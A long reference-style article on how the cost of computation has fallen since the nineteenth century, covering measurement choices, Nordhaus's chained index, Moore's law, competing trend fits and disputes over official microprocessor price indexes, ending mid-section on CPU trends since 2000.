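# The falling cost of computation since the nineteenth century

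## How the cost of computation is measured

The cost of computation is the price of a given amount of arithmetic or other data processing. It has fallen since the nineteenth century, slowly until about the Second World War and very quickly afterwards. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that, adjusted for inflation, a standard calculation cost about seven trillion times less in 2006 than in 1850, when clerks worked by hand.

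Most researchers track price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, which is the inverse of the cost of computation. They usually adjust for inflation and summarize growth as a doubling time, the number of years price-performance takes to double. Published doubling times range from about one year to more than four. Some of this variation reflects real changes of pace between periods, but much of it comes from differences in what researchers count as computing and as cost.

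### From clerks to GPUs

People did most calculation by hand until around 1900. Mechanical calculators had existed since the seventeenth century but were still rare in 1880. Nordhaus estimates that makers had built about 690 by then, and 910,000 by 1920. Electromechanical calculators appear in his data from 1902. Next came machines that computed with relays, which are electrically operated switches (1939 to 1944), then vacuum tubes (1942 to 1961) and transistors (1956 to 1979). The microprocessor, a complete processor on one chip, dates from 1971. The latest hardware is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that does many calculations in parallel and is now the main hardware for AI. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) studies GPUs from Nvidia, the dominant maker, starting with a 2007 card.

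### What counts as an operation

Almost every commercial machine before the Second World War could only add, so the usable measure for that period is the time a machine takes to add numbers of a fixed length. Nordhaus set his unit at the speed of a person who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. If an early machine could not multiply, he assumed that its operator added repeatedly.

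For electronic computers, engineers began to count instructions, the elementary commands that a processor carries out, and to quote millions of instructions per second, or MIPS:

MIPS = clock rate / (cycles per instruction × 10⁶)

A processor whose clock ticks 3 billion times a second, and which needs one tick per instruction, runs at 3,000 MIPS. The trouble is that instructions differ. Some designs offer 200 to 400 of them and others only 30 to 50, and the same program can take more instructions on one machine than on another. The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed a measure that depends less on the design, the amount of information a machine delivers per second:

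computing power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

The formula's denominator is the average time for one operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. The numerator increases with memory and with the length of the machine's "words", the groups of binary digits it handles at once. Historians can find or estimate these inputs for nearly every computer since 1940. But the formula leaves out much of what modern computers do, including anything that depends on software.

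In scientific and AI computing, the unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic operation on numbers that can have a fractional part. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, counts as two FLOP.

Counting instructions rather than FLOPs can change the trend, even within one collection of machines. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found that MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years and FLOP/s per dollar every 7.7 years, which are doubling times of 1.7 and 2.3 years.

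Benchmarks come closer to measuring what buyers want, because they time a computer on real tasks such as compiling a program, playing chess or modeling the flow of a fluid. But someone has to pick the tasks and weight them, and Nordhaus found no benchmark whose weights reflected the economic importance of the work. He compared two office benchmarks on the same 30 personal computers, tested between December 1998 and November 1999. Performance per dollar rose 46 percent a year on one and 27 percent a year on the other. These estimates cover only eleven months and have wide margins of error. Nordhaus asked the publishers about the gap but got no explanation.

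Numerical precision matters most for recent chips. It is the number of bits, or binary digits, that a chip uses for each number. Most scientific work uses 64 or 32 bits, while AI uses 16, 8 or even 4. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed, so a GPU's specification sheet lists several speeds. In *To Store or To Regenerate?*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted two trends to the same data-center GPUs. With precision fixed at 16 bits, the price of a unit of speed fell by about 30 percent a year. When they rated each chip at the lowest precision that its specialized AI circuits supported, the price fell by about 41 percent a year.

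Del Sozzo and colleagues object to mixing precisions in this way because a 4-bit operation does less than a 16-bit one, and chip designers cannot keep halving the number of bits. They calculate that mixing precisions makes a popular estimate of GPU progress nearly twice as high as theirs. But a buyer whose AI model works well at 4 bits does get the extra speed. The research group Epoch AI compromises by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits, so that one 16-bit operation counts as much as two 8-bit ones.

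### Peak speed and achieved speed

Manufacturers publish the speed a chip would reach if every part of it were busy all the time, but programs rarely reach that speed. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), IBM's Power 7 processor could complete at most six instructions per clock cycle and Intel's Pentium at most four, but processors of this kind averaged slightly more than one on many programs. AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* (2015) judged theoretical speeds for GPUs to be between somewhat optimistic and ten times too high.

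Researchers use peak figures anyway, because they exist for every chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that no single benchmark covers all the GPUs released since 2007. Peak figures would give the right growth rate, though the wrong level, if programs always reached the same fraction of the peak, but that is doubtful for GPUs. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' sample of each year's fastest models, 16-bit speed grew by 69 percent a year, while the rate at which chips can fetch data from memory grew by only 30 percent. Growth in peak speed therefore probably overstates the gain for work that moves a lot of data.

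### Which product, and which price

The measured cost of computation depends on whether one uses the price of the processor or of the whole computer. In late 2005 an Intel Pentium 4 cost $218, and the Dell desktop that contained it cost $809. Computing speed per dollar is therefore 3.7 times higher when calculated from the chip's price. The gap can be much smaller for a server. AI Impacts found a $30,000 server whose four processors cost $22,000. The choice of price can also affect the trend, since disks, cases and ports tend to get cheaper more slowly than processors. Nordhaus illustrated this by supposing that computing made up all of a computer's cost in 1965 and a quarter of it in 2005. Under that assumption, leaving out the other parts would change the measured price decline from 45 to 48 percent a year.

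The measured cost also depends on whether one uses the best product on sale or the average purchase. Epoch AI divided the combined speed of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. At the end of 2025, the average dollar bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second (operations multiplied by their number of bits). The best chip in the sample, Google's TPU v6e, provided 3.6 × 10¹² per dollar. Part of that difference arises because Google designs this chip for itself, so Epoch AI used the price Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's profit.

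Adjusting for inflation makes a modest difference over a few years. Epoch AI's average grew by 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025 in constant dollars and by 45 percent in current dollars, the dollars buyers paid at the time. Over a century and a half, the adjustment makes a large difference, and so does whether the cost of computing is compared with prices or with wages. Nordhaus's factor of seven trillion is the fall in cost relative to prices in general. Relative to wages, which rose faster than prices, the cost fell by a factor of 73 trillion.

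Most series use purchase prices and leave out running costs. The chart of GPU price-performance from Our World in Data (2026), for instance, excludes electricity, cooling and buildings, and uses peak speed at 32-bit precision. Many users rent their computing, and rents depend on scarcity as well as technology. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100, a GPU introduced in 2022, cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. A series that assigns each chip one purchase price would show no change over those months, even though the cost of renting the same computation rose by 38 percent. Posted rents can also differ from negotiated ones, because providers rarely change their posted prices and negotiate most large contracts in private.

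### A worked example: the yearly cost of owning a machine

To put clerks, calculators and computers on one scale, Nordhaus charged each machine a yearly cost. He multiplied its price by the sum of an interest rate, for the money tied up in it, and a depreciation rate, for its loss of value. He set both at 10 percent and assumed 2,000 hours of use a year, about the working year of an office. He also added operating costs, which this example leaves out at first. For a $10,000 machine that performs 10¹² operations per second:

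- yearly cost: $10,000 × (0.10 + 0.10) = $2,000
- cost per hour: $2,000 / 2,000 hours = $1
- operations per dollar: 10¹² per second × 3,600 seconds = 3.6 × 10¹⁵

If the owner runs the machine all year, or 8,760 hours, the yearly cost is still $2,000. An hour then costs about 23 cents, and a dollar buys about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, 4.4 times as many from the same hardware.

Electricity makes up a larger share of the busy machine's hourly cost. If each machine draws 500 watts and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the rate Zheng and colleagues use for data centers, electricity adds 4 cents to every hour of use. That is 4 percent of the office machine's hourly cost and about 18 percent of the busy machine's.

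Depreciation of 10 percent a year is low for a product that newer models overtake so quickly. AI Impacts spread the price of a GPU over three years. If the machine's price is spread the same way and interest stays at $1,000 a year, the machine costs about $4,333 a year, and a dollar buys only 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations at 2,000 hours of use a year.

These assumptions affect the level of price-performance. They do not affect its growth rate as long as the researcher applies the same percentages and hours to every machine, because a constant factor cancels out in comparisons between years. A move from office computers to data centers that run around the clock would add to the growth rate, but a calculation that assumes a fixed 2,000 hours leaves out this increase.

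### Converting between rates

Suppose price-performance grows at a continuous rate g, so that after t years it is e^(gt) times its starting level. Then:

- doubling time = ln 2 / g = 0.693 / g
- tenfold time = ln 10 / g = 2.303 / g, which is 3.32 times the doubling time
- yearly rise in price-performance = e^g − 1
- yearly fall in cost = 1 − e^(−g)

| Yearly rise in price-performance | Yearly fall in cost | Continuous rate g | Doubling time (years) | Tenfold time (years) |
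|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13% | 0.14 | 5.0 | 16.5 |
| 25% | 20% | 0.22 | 3.1 | 10.3 |
| 50% | 33% | 0.41 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| 75% | 43% | 0.56 | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.69 | 1.0 | 3.3 |

A 50 percent rise in price-performance means that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation, so a given calculation costs 1/1.5 of what it did, a fall of 33 percent. The percentage fall in cost is always smaller than the equivalent rise in price-performance. For example, the 30 percent yearly fall that Zheng and colleagues found at 16 bits is equivalent to a 43 percent yearly rise in price-performance.

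Growth rates can also cause confusion because Nordhaus reports the continuous (logarithmic) rate g as a percentage. When he writes that performance per dollar on one benchmark grew by 52 percent a year between 1992 and 2002, the ordinary yearly increase is 68 percent. The difference is large at high rates. For example, a logarithmic rate of 69.3 percent is an ordinary increase of 100 percent, or a doubling every year.

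Other studies plot base-10 logarithms, in which one unit is a factor of ten. In one data set that AI Impacts reviewed, the logarithm of MIPS per dollar rose from about −0.7 to 2.8 in the first 14 years of this century. A rise of 3.5 units over that period is a tenfold gain every four years, or about 78 percent a year. Mistaking the figures for natural logarithms would give 28 percent a year.

### Moore's law

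Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It began as a statement about manufacturing cost. Gordon Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, explained that adding components to a chip at first lowers the cost of each one, because they share the same piece of silicon and package. Beyond some point, more chips come out defective and the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

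Ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth since 1959 into its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20, finer lines for about 32, and better design of circuits and devices for about 100. Designers had nearly used up the gains from better design, so Moore forecast that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Nordhaus gives Moore's revised figure as 18 months, but the figure in the 1975 paper is two years.

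Transistor count, speed and cost per operation have changed at different rates. Moore predicted in 1965 that by 1970 the chip with the lowest cost per component would carry 20 times as many components, and each component would cost a tenth as much. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, the economist Kenneth Flamm estimates that the cost of manufacturing a transistor fell by 20 to 30 percent a year over the long run. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years and the chip's price stayed the same, the cost per transistor would fall by 29 percent a year.

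A processor's speed depends on its clock rate and how much work it does per cycle, as well as its number of transistors. From 1982 to 2001, by Nordhaus's measure, computer power grew 18 percent a year faster than Moore's law would imply. After about 2004, clock rates stalled and the speed of programs that run one step at a time improved much more slowly, although manufacturers kept adding transistors.

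A faster chip may also cost more. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that, in their sample of each year's fastest Nvidia GPUs, 16-bit speed rose by 69 percent a year from 2007 to 2025 and launch prices rose by 23 percent a year. Speed per current dollar therefore grew by roughly 37 percent a year, doubling every 2.2 years, while chip speed doubled every 1.3 years.

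## Series built from historical machines

Nordhaus estimated the seven-trillion-fold fall in the cost of computation by collecting the prices and speeds of old machines and fitting a trend to them. He first published the series in *The Progress of Computing* (2001) and revised it in 2007. Other researchers who have built similar series broadly agree on the average pace of the fall since the 1940s, though they share much of their data. They disagree about whether that pace has been steady or has accelerated.

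### Nordhaus's chained index

The 2007 version covers 253 devices, from a clerk with pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. No single test applies to all of them, so Nordhaus joined several measures end to end. He used addition time for devices up to about 1944. He used instructions per second for the mainframes that followed, along with a formula that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation published in 1966. Like Moravec's formula, Knight's rates machines higher for more memory and longer words. But it also counts the time a machine spends on input and output, and Knight calibrated it to the performance of actual machines. Nordhaus used benchmark programs for recent decades.

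Two measures can be joined if at least one machine has a rating on both. For example, engineers conventionally rate the VAX 11-780, a computer of the late 1970s, at 1 MIPS, and on Nordhaus's scale it is about 150 million times as fast as a clerk.

An error in linking one machine to the next affects every later machine in the series, so Nordhaus checked the whole chain against plain arithmetic. On a 1.7 GHz Dell computer, a short program did 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds and a trillion additions in 315 seconds. With Moravec's weights of seven additions to one multiplication, the average operation took about 0.35 billionths of a second, compared with 16 seconds for the clerk, which makes the Dell about 46 billion times as fast. Adjusting for memory and word length, as the formula does, adds another factor of ten and makes the Dell 470 billion times as powerful as hand calculation,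 compared with 410 billion in the chained index. The 15 percent gap is tiny over such a range, but the check covers only addition and multiplication. For other work, Nordhaus thinks the index probably understates progress, because no machine of 1900, at any price, could have done most of what a modern computer does.

In Nordhaus's data, a million standard computations take a clerk 278 hours and cost about $458 in 2006 prices. They cost $92 on the median device of 1900 to 1939, 3 cents on the median computer of the 1960s, and about $1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ on the median computer of 2000 to 2006. Nordhaus's results show a total gain by a factor of 7.1 trillion in performance per constant dollar and 2 trillion in speed alone. His conclusion, however, gives 2 trillion as the gain in performance per constant dollar, and that figure is sometimes quoted as the total.

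Almost all of this came after the Second World War. Nordhaus tested for the year in which the trend was most likely to have changed and got 1944, though the data cannot separate it from neighboring years. Before 1945 his fitted cost falls by 0.6 percent a year, with a standard error of 1.0, so it may not have fallen at all. For the later period he fitted a line that could change slope every ten years. His logarithmic rates convert as follows:

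| Period | Fall in real cost per year (logarithmic) | Yearly rise in price-performance | Doubling time (years) | Tenfold time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 57% | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 53% | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 44% | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 24% | 3.2 | 10.7 |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 110% | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 84% | 1.1 | 3.8 |

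Only the accelerations of 1945 and 1985 are statistically clear. Nordhaus could not determine when the slowdown before 1985 began or what caused it. When he compared the median machines of successive decades, the decline in cost had already slowed to 31 percent a year between the 1960s and the 1970s, and it was 29 percent a year between the 1970s and the 1980s.

The 2001 version gives average growth of 55 percent a year from 1940, while the 2007 version gives 45 percent from 1945. The difference is mostly a change of convention rather than a downward revision. The 2001 figures appear to be ordinary compound rates, and 55 percent compounded is a logarithmic rate of 44 percent, close to the 2007 figure. At either rate, price-performance grew tenfold about every five years.

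### Weak data before 1945

Nordhaus and a colleague found performance data for 32 technologies from before 1940, but he considers both the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12. Part of his evidence on how fast clerks worked comes from Burroughs, a company that sold adding machines. In 1909 Burroughs reported that a clerk needed nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with one of its machines.

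The abacus is even harder to rate. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese champion took an average of 75 seconds to add 50 numbers, and the US Army's best local operator of an electric calculator took 120. Nordhaus infers that a champion with an abacus was about four and a half times as fast as a person working by hand. But someone with the lowest grade of license was only about 10 percent faster than a person working by hand, judging by the Japanese licensing examinations of the 1950s.

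Estimates of the performance of early machines differ by as much as a factor of three. This hardly affects the total gain, which is in the trillions, but it matters a great deal for the prewar trend because Nordhaus puts the entire improvement from skilled clerks to the calculators of the 1920s and 1930s at perhaps a factor of ten.

### Other compilations and their shared data

Sandberg and Bostrom published their estimates in a 2008 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on whole brain emulation, the simulation of a complete brain on a computer. They wanted to know when the necessary hardware would be affordable. They used processor prices and speeds compiled by John McCallum and converted all prices to 2007 dollars.

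Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 5.9 years. They calculated the interval by bootstrapping, or refitting the trend to many random resamples of the data. It is narrow because the calculation assumes one constant rate. When they fitted 20-year stretches separately, the tenfold times clustered around 4.4, 8.7 and 3.5 years, with the slowest growth in the 1970s and 1980s. They suggest that makers of cheap home computers chose less powerful processors in those decades to save money. For their forecasts they used the wider range of 3.5 to 8.7 years, which is a better guide to the uncertainty.

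The tenfold time of 7.7 years for FLOP/s per dollar is less certain, with an interval of 6.5 to 9.2 years. It is based on results from LINPACK, a benchmark that solves systems of linear equations, which fewer machines have run. Among computers with both ratings, a tenfold rise in MIPS corresponded to a rise of about 7.8 times in FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom wondered whether this gap arose because early machines needed several instructions for one numerical operation. In the more reliable estimates, from five-year windows between 1970 and 2000, the two measures rose almost in proportion. The difference between 5.6 and 7.7 years may therefore partly reflect which machines had LINPACK scores.

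*A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2006) covers the storage and transmission of information as well as computing, in many cases over more than a century. In a 2008 sequel on energy technology, Koh and Magee estimated annual progress at 19 to 37 percent for information technologies and 3 to 13 percent for energy technologies. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (Muehlhauser and Rieber, 2014) extended their computing series with prices and speeds from hardware websites.

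In 2015, AI Impacts compared four collections: Nordhaus's 2001 version, Sandberg and Bostrom's, Muehlhauser and Rieber's, and a Wikipedia list of the cheapest hardware that could perform a billion FLOP/s. AI Impacts concluded that price-performance had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous 25 years, measured in either MIPS or FLOP/s, and about every five years since the 1940s, measured in MIPS.

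| Compilation | Measure | Period | Tenfold time (years) | Main origin of the computing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 2001 | Standard operations per second per constant dollar | 1940–2001 | About 5 | Moravec |
| Nordhaus, 2007 | Chained index per 2006 dollar | 1945–2006 | About 5 | US Army surveys, Knight, McCallum |
| Koh and Magee, 2006 | Storage, transmission and computing, with and without cost | Over a century in most series | 7 to 13 | Moravec |
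| Muehlhauser and Rieber, 2014 | MIPS per constant dollar | 1940–2014 | About 5 | Koh and Magee, hardware websites |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | MIPS per 2007 dollar | 1940s to early 2000s | 5.6 | McCallum |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | FLOP/s per 2007 dollar (LINPACK) | 1940s to early 2000s | 7.7 | McCallum |
| AI Impacts, 2015 | MIPS or FLOP/s per dollar | About 1990–2015 | About 4 | The collections it reviewed |
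| AI Impacts, 2015 | MIPS per dollar | 1940s–2015 | About 5 | The collections it reviewed |

The agreement on about five years is weaker confirmation than it seems. Moravec's list of machines supplied much of the data for Nordhaus's first version and for Koh and Magee, and through them for Muehlhauser and Rieber. AI Impacts counted Sandberg and Bostrom's collection as more independent, because its source, McCallum, does not appear to have drawn directly on Moravec. But Nordhaus's 2007 revision also takes its data on later computers, up to 2003, from McCallum. So these rates rest on perhaps two substantial bodies of evidence, and AI Impacts suspected that even those went back to similar sources. It recommended checking Moravec's data because so many people had reused it.

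The Wikipedia list adds little. It implies that the price of computation fell tenfold every 3.9 years over 54 years, but it has only two entries from before 1990. AI Impacts could not verify the list's 2015 price after trying for about half an hour, and that price was less than a tenth of the prices it had found itself. AI Impacts relied on Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 7.7 years for the long-run trend in FLOP/s, so its long-run figure is not a separate estimate.

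Rankings of supercomputers show faster growth, but they measure speed without accounting for price. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that performance on the Top500 list of the world's fastest machines grew tenfold every 3.7 years from 1993 to 2008. Over that period, builders were putting more and more processors into each machine. Computation on a supercomputer can also be more expensive. Nordhaus estimates that a stock IBM supercomputer of 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a Dell personal computer of 2004.

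### Constant or accelerating growth

A single tenfold time for a whole period assumes a constant exponential trend, which is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Koh and Magee thought such a trend described their data best and saw no sudden jumps, even when one technology replaced another. In *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, Magee (2008) suggested that progress is exponential because engineers build on accumulated knowledge, making each year's improvement proportional to the capability already reached. He called the historical trends "noisy" exponentials.

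Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, refitted six of Koh and Magee's series and rejected that description. The series cover storage, transmission and speed of computation, each with and without cost. They contain only record performances, so a machine counts only if no earlier one had matched it. Koh and Magee had fitted straight lines to the logarithms and assumed that the errors were independent. Nagy and colleagues found that the points departed from those lines in a systematic way. They allowed nearby errors to be correlated and used a more flexible curve for performance y at time t:

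y(t) = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

Here α and β set the level and the pace, and λ is the shape parameter. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary exponential e^(α + βt). Growth is slower than exponential if λ is positive and superexponential if λ is negative. In the superexponential case, the doubling time shrinks and the curve bends upward on a logarithmic chart.

A negative λ also implies infinite performance at a finite date. The expression in square brackets falls steadily over time, and because the exponent 1/λ is negative, performance rises as the bracket shrinks and becomes infinite when it reaches zero. The doubling time falls each year by 0.693 times the absolute value of λ. For example, if λ is −0.1 and the doubling time is two years in 2000, it falls by about 0.07 years annually and reaches zero around 2029.

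No machine can be infinitely fast, so a trend that reaches infinite speed on a finite date must break down before then. Nagy and colleagues estimated such dates for all six series, but the margins of error were too wide for the dates to mean much. They also distinguished this mathematical singularity from the "technological singularity" of futurist writing.

In all six series the estimate of λ was negative, and the approximate 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero. Nagy and colleagues also compared the single exponential with two exponentials that meet at a break date estimated from the data. The two-piece version fit better in every series according to a likelihood ratio test, which checks whether the extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would.

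They could not establish which kind of acceleration had occurred. There were three candidates:

- a hyperbola, the curve with a negative λ, whose doubling time falls to zero at a finite date;
- a double exponential, which the futurist Ray Kurzweil had proposed, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially and the doubling time shrinks without ever reaching zero;
- two joined exponentials, whose doubling time changes once.

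These curves nearly coincide over the years with data, but their extrapolations differ enormously. Nagy and colleagues scored them with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes each additional parameter. Two joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, despite having one more parameter, while the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. The differences were too small to rank the three with any confidence.

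Nagy and colleagues also sketched a mechanism that could produce their formula. In it, an innovation needs many separate advances and arrives when the last one is complete. Under some further assumptions about cost, performance then follows the curve above. But λ can have either sign in this derivation, so the mechanism gives no independent reason to expect acceleration.

Nordhaus sees a single sharp break around the Second World War, when electronic computers replaced mechanical calculators. Nagy and colleagues decline to treat a fitted break date as a technological revolution. They argue that someone who allows two trends has no reason to rule out a third, and they expect a two-piece curve to predict poorly. Nordhaus's break does not rest on fitting alone, since it coincides with a known change of technology. But his own results show more than one break, because growth also accelerated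 clearly in 1985. They do not fit a smooth superexponential curve either. Doubling times on such a curve would shrink throughout, but his lengthen from 1.5 years after the war to 3.2 years in 1975–1985 before they shorten.

Much of the dispute depends on how quickly calculators improved before 1940. The faster they improved, the more plausible a smooth curve is and the less the arrival of electronics looks like a break. In the extended Koh and Magee data, AI Impacts measured a gain of about 250 times over 48 years before the 1940s, or tenfold every 20 years, while Nordhaus has almost no trend for that period. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, put the gain in calculating speed over manual methods at a thousandfold by 1940, a hundred times Nordhaus's factor of ten. Everyone's data are poorest for these years.

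The rejection of a constant exponential also depends on how one treats random variation. In 2011, Nagy and colleagues assumed that departures from the trend fade with time. Farmer, a co-author, later studied many technologies with François Lafond. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) summarize that 2016 work as showing that long-term trends are random walks around an exponential. In a random walk, the effects of good and bad years accumulate. Such a series can bend upward for decades by chance, so curvature in a single history is weaker evidence of acceleration than it would be if departures faded.

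Extrapolating any of these curves is risky, as Nagy and colleagues themselves warn. In Magee's example, an S-shaped curve fitted to Moore's original data levels off at fewer than 10,000 components per chip, but by 2008 chips had about a billion.

Nagy and colleagues took their data from Koh and Magee's 2006 paper, so the series end by the mid-2000s and contain almost nothing from after clock rates stalled in 2004. Muehlhauser and Rieber's extension to 2014 offers a limited check. They judged that MIPS per dollar was still growing exponentially, although AI Impacts noticed a sharp drop in the last few years of their data, which seemed to include only conventional processors. Storage prices departed from their trend more obviously. The cost of a gigabyte on a hard drive had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose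 for a while, then stayed comparatively flat until at least 2014.

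## Official price indexes, chip costs and the slowdown after 2004

Governments also track the price of computers and chips, because they need to separate price changes from growth in output. Nordhaus found that the cost of computation fell markedly faster than official computer prices. One reason for such a gap is that an official index covers the whole machine, including parts that got cheaper more slowly than computation. Another is that statisticians often adjust for quality by valuing a fixed list of components. Coyle and Hampton (2023) explain in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* that Nordhaus rejected this method because the components that affect speed change over time, and their value does not always rise in a straight line.

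Economists have argued most about the official US index for microprocessors. It fell 48 percent a year from 2000 to 2004 but only 6 percent a year from 2009 to 2013.

### Matched-model and hedonic indexes

A matched-model index tracks the price of each model from one period to the next and averages the changes. It never compares a new model with the one it replaces. The method works well if sellers cut the prices of old models when better ones arrive.

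In the invented example below, each new chip is twice as fast as an old one at the same price, and the maker never discounts old chips.

| Chip | Speed | List price, year 1 | List price, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, old | 100 | $100 | $100 |
| Fast, old | 200 | $200 | $200 |
| Basic, new | 200 | not yet on sale | $100 |
| Fast, new | 400 | not yet on sale | $200 |

The matched-model index compares each old chip's price with its own earlier price and shows no change. But $100 buys twice as much speed as it did in year 1, so the cost of computation has halved.

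A hedonic index estimates how price depends on quality. In its simplest form, the regression is:

ln(price) = a + b × ln(speed) + d × Y

Here Y is 0 in the first year and 1 in the second, b measures how much more buyers pay for a faster chip, and d is the change in price at a given speed. If the regression includes each chip only in the year of its launch, b is 1 and d is −0.693, a fall of 50 percent. If it includes all six list prices, b is 0.6 and the fall is 19 percent. The old chips still have list prices in the second year, but few people would pay them. A hedonic index can therefore miss much of the decline too.

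### The dispute over Intel's list prices

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, argue that something like this happened to the official index. Intel, the dominant maker, used to cut its list prices as chips aged. It cut the price within a year for every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001, about 60 percent of those introduced from 2004 to 2009, and about 20 percent of those introduced from 2010 to 2012.

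Intel does not publish what customers actually pay for each chip. It may have stopped cutting prices or given large buyers discounts that did not appear on its price list. In either case, Byrne and colleagues consider prices from a chip's first year the most reliable. They built hedonic indexes for Intel desktop chips, measuring quality with benchmark scores from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a nonprofit consortium. For comparison, they ran regressions on technical features such as clock rate and number of cores.

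| Index | Fall per year, 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official microprocessor index | 48% | 26% | 6% |
| Hedonic, SPEC scores, first-year prices | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| Hedonic, SPEC scores, all list prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Hedonic, technical features, first-year prices | 41% | 18% | 14% |

These rates are in current dollars. For 2009–2013, the first-year index with SPEC scores implies that quality per dollar doubled every 1.3 years, while the official index implies that it doubled every 11 years.

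Quality per dollar differs from computation per dollar. In the regressions from 2007 on, a chip that was 1 percent faster cost about 2.6 percent more, so a chip twice as fast cost about six times as much. The index therefore counts a doubling of speed as a sixfold gain in quality.

Other figures from Byrne and colleagues imply that performance per dollar grew by roughly 45 percent a year, doubling about every 1.9 years. SPEC performance rose by 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013, and the average list price of new chips fell by 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013. This estimate may be too high, because the mix of chips with SPEC scores changed. The average launch price of chips with scores fell from $511 in 2000–2004 to $210 in 2010–2013, while the average for chips without scores fell only from $198 to $170.

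In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Kenneth Flamm finds a real slowdown. His hedonic index also uses Intel's list prices, but it controls for technical features, including power use and the chip's design family. It falls by only a few percent a year from 2010 to 2014. He argues that these features affect manufacturing cost as well as speed, so a regression on speed alone can mismeasure price changes. In his simulation, quality-adjusted prices fell by $10, but a regression on speed alone estimated a fall of $75. The regression overestimated the value of extra speed because one simulated feature added far more to a chip's price than to its speed.

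The simulation shows that such a bias is possible but does not measure it in real data. Flamm's index also has a weakness, because it compares adjacent price lists and gives each design family a separate price level. If Intel launches a new design that offers more speed for the money, the index treats the gain as part of the new family's price level, not as a fall in price. It therefore records only price changes within families, much as a matched-model index would.

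Flamm has stronger evidence from outside Intel. Korean export prices for DRAM, the main working memory of computers, fell by 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose by 2 percent a year until 2016. Weaker competition may partly explain the change, since three firms had 80 to 90 percent of sales by 2011. The quality-adjusted prices that contract manufacturers charged for finished silicon wafers fell by 16 percent in 2005 but by only 8 percent in 2010.

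Both sides agree that growth in processor performance slowed. In Flamm's data, Intel desktop chips' scores on single tasks rose by 58 to 64 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, by about a third a year until 2004, and by 17 to 25 percent a year from 2005 to 2016. The cost of computation on these chips therefore probably fell more slowly after 2004, though the official index greatly exaggerated the slowdown.

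The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the official index, stopped publishing the microprocessor series in 2015, apparently to protect confidential data. It continued to work on the method, and its economists Sawyer and So responded to the debate over bias in *A new approach for quality adjusting PPI microprocessors* (2018). The Bureau adopted separate hedonic models for desktop and server chips, to be re-estimated every quarter. Each model includes a benchmark score and technical features chosen by a selection procedure, so it combines elements of Byrne's and Flamm's approaches. In the examples published with the models, quality-adjusted prices rose by 0.7 percent for desktop chips and did not change for server chips, but a single comparison between two periods is weak evidence of a trend. The Bureau later added a correction for the error introduced by converting logarithmic results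 back into prices.

The problem with list prices has persisted. Adams and Sawyer (2024) report in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* that microprocessor prices change mainly when new products replace old ones. The index's measured price change therefore depends largely on the adjustment for quality.

### CPUs, GPUs and cloud computing since 2000

Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 instead of using official indexes. They matched SPEC scores for CPUs (central processing units, the general-purpose processors in most computers) to prices from hardware websites, in 2021 dollars. SPEC's "speed" scores measure how quickly a machine finishes one task, and its "rate" scores measure how much work it completes while running several tasks at once. Each has an integer and a floating-point version, making four benchmarks. Coyle and Hampton then fitted a trend that could change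 slope in 2005 and 2015.

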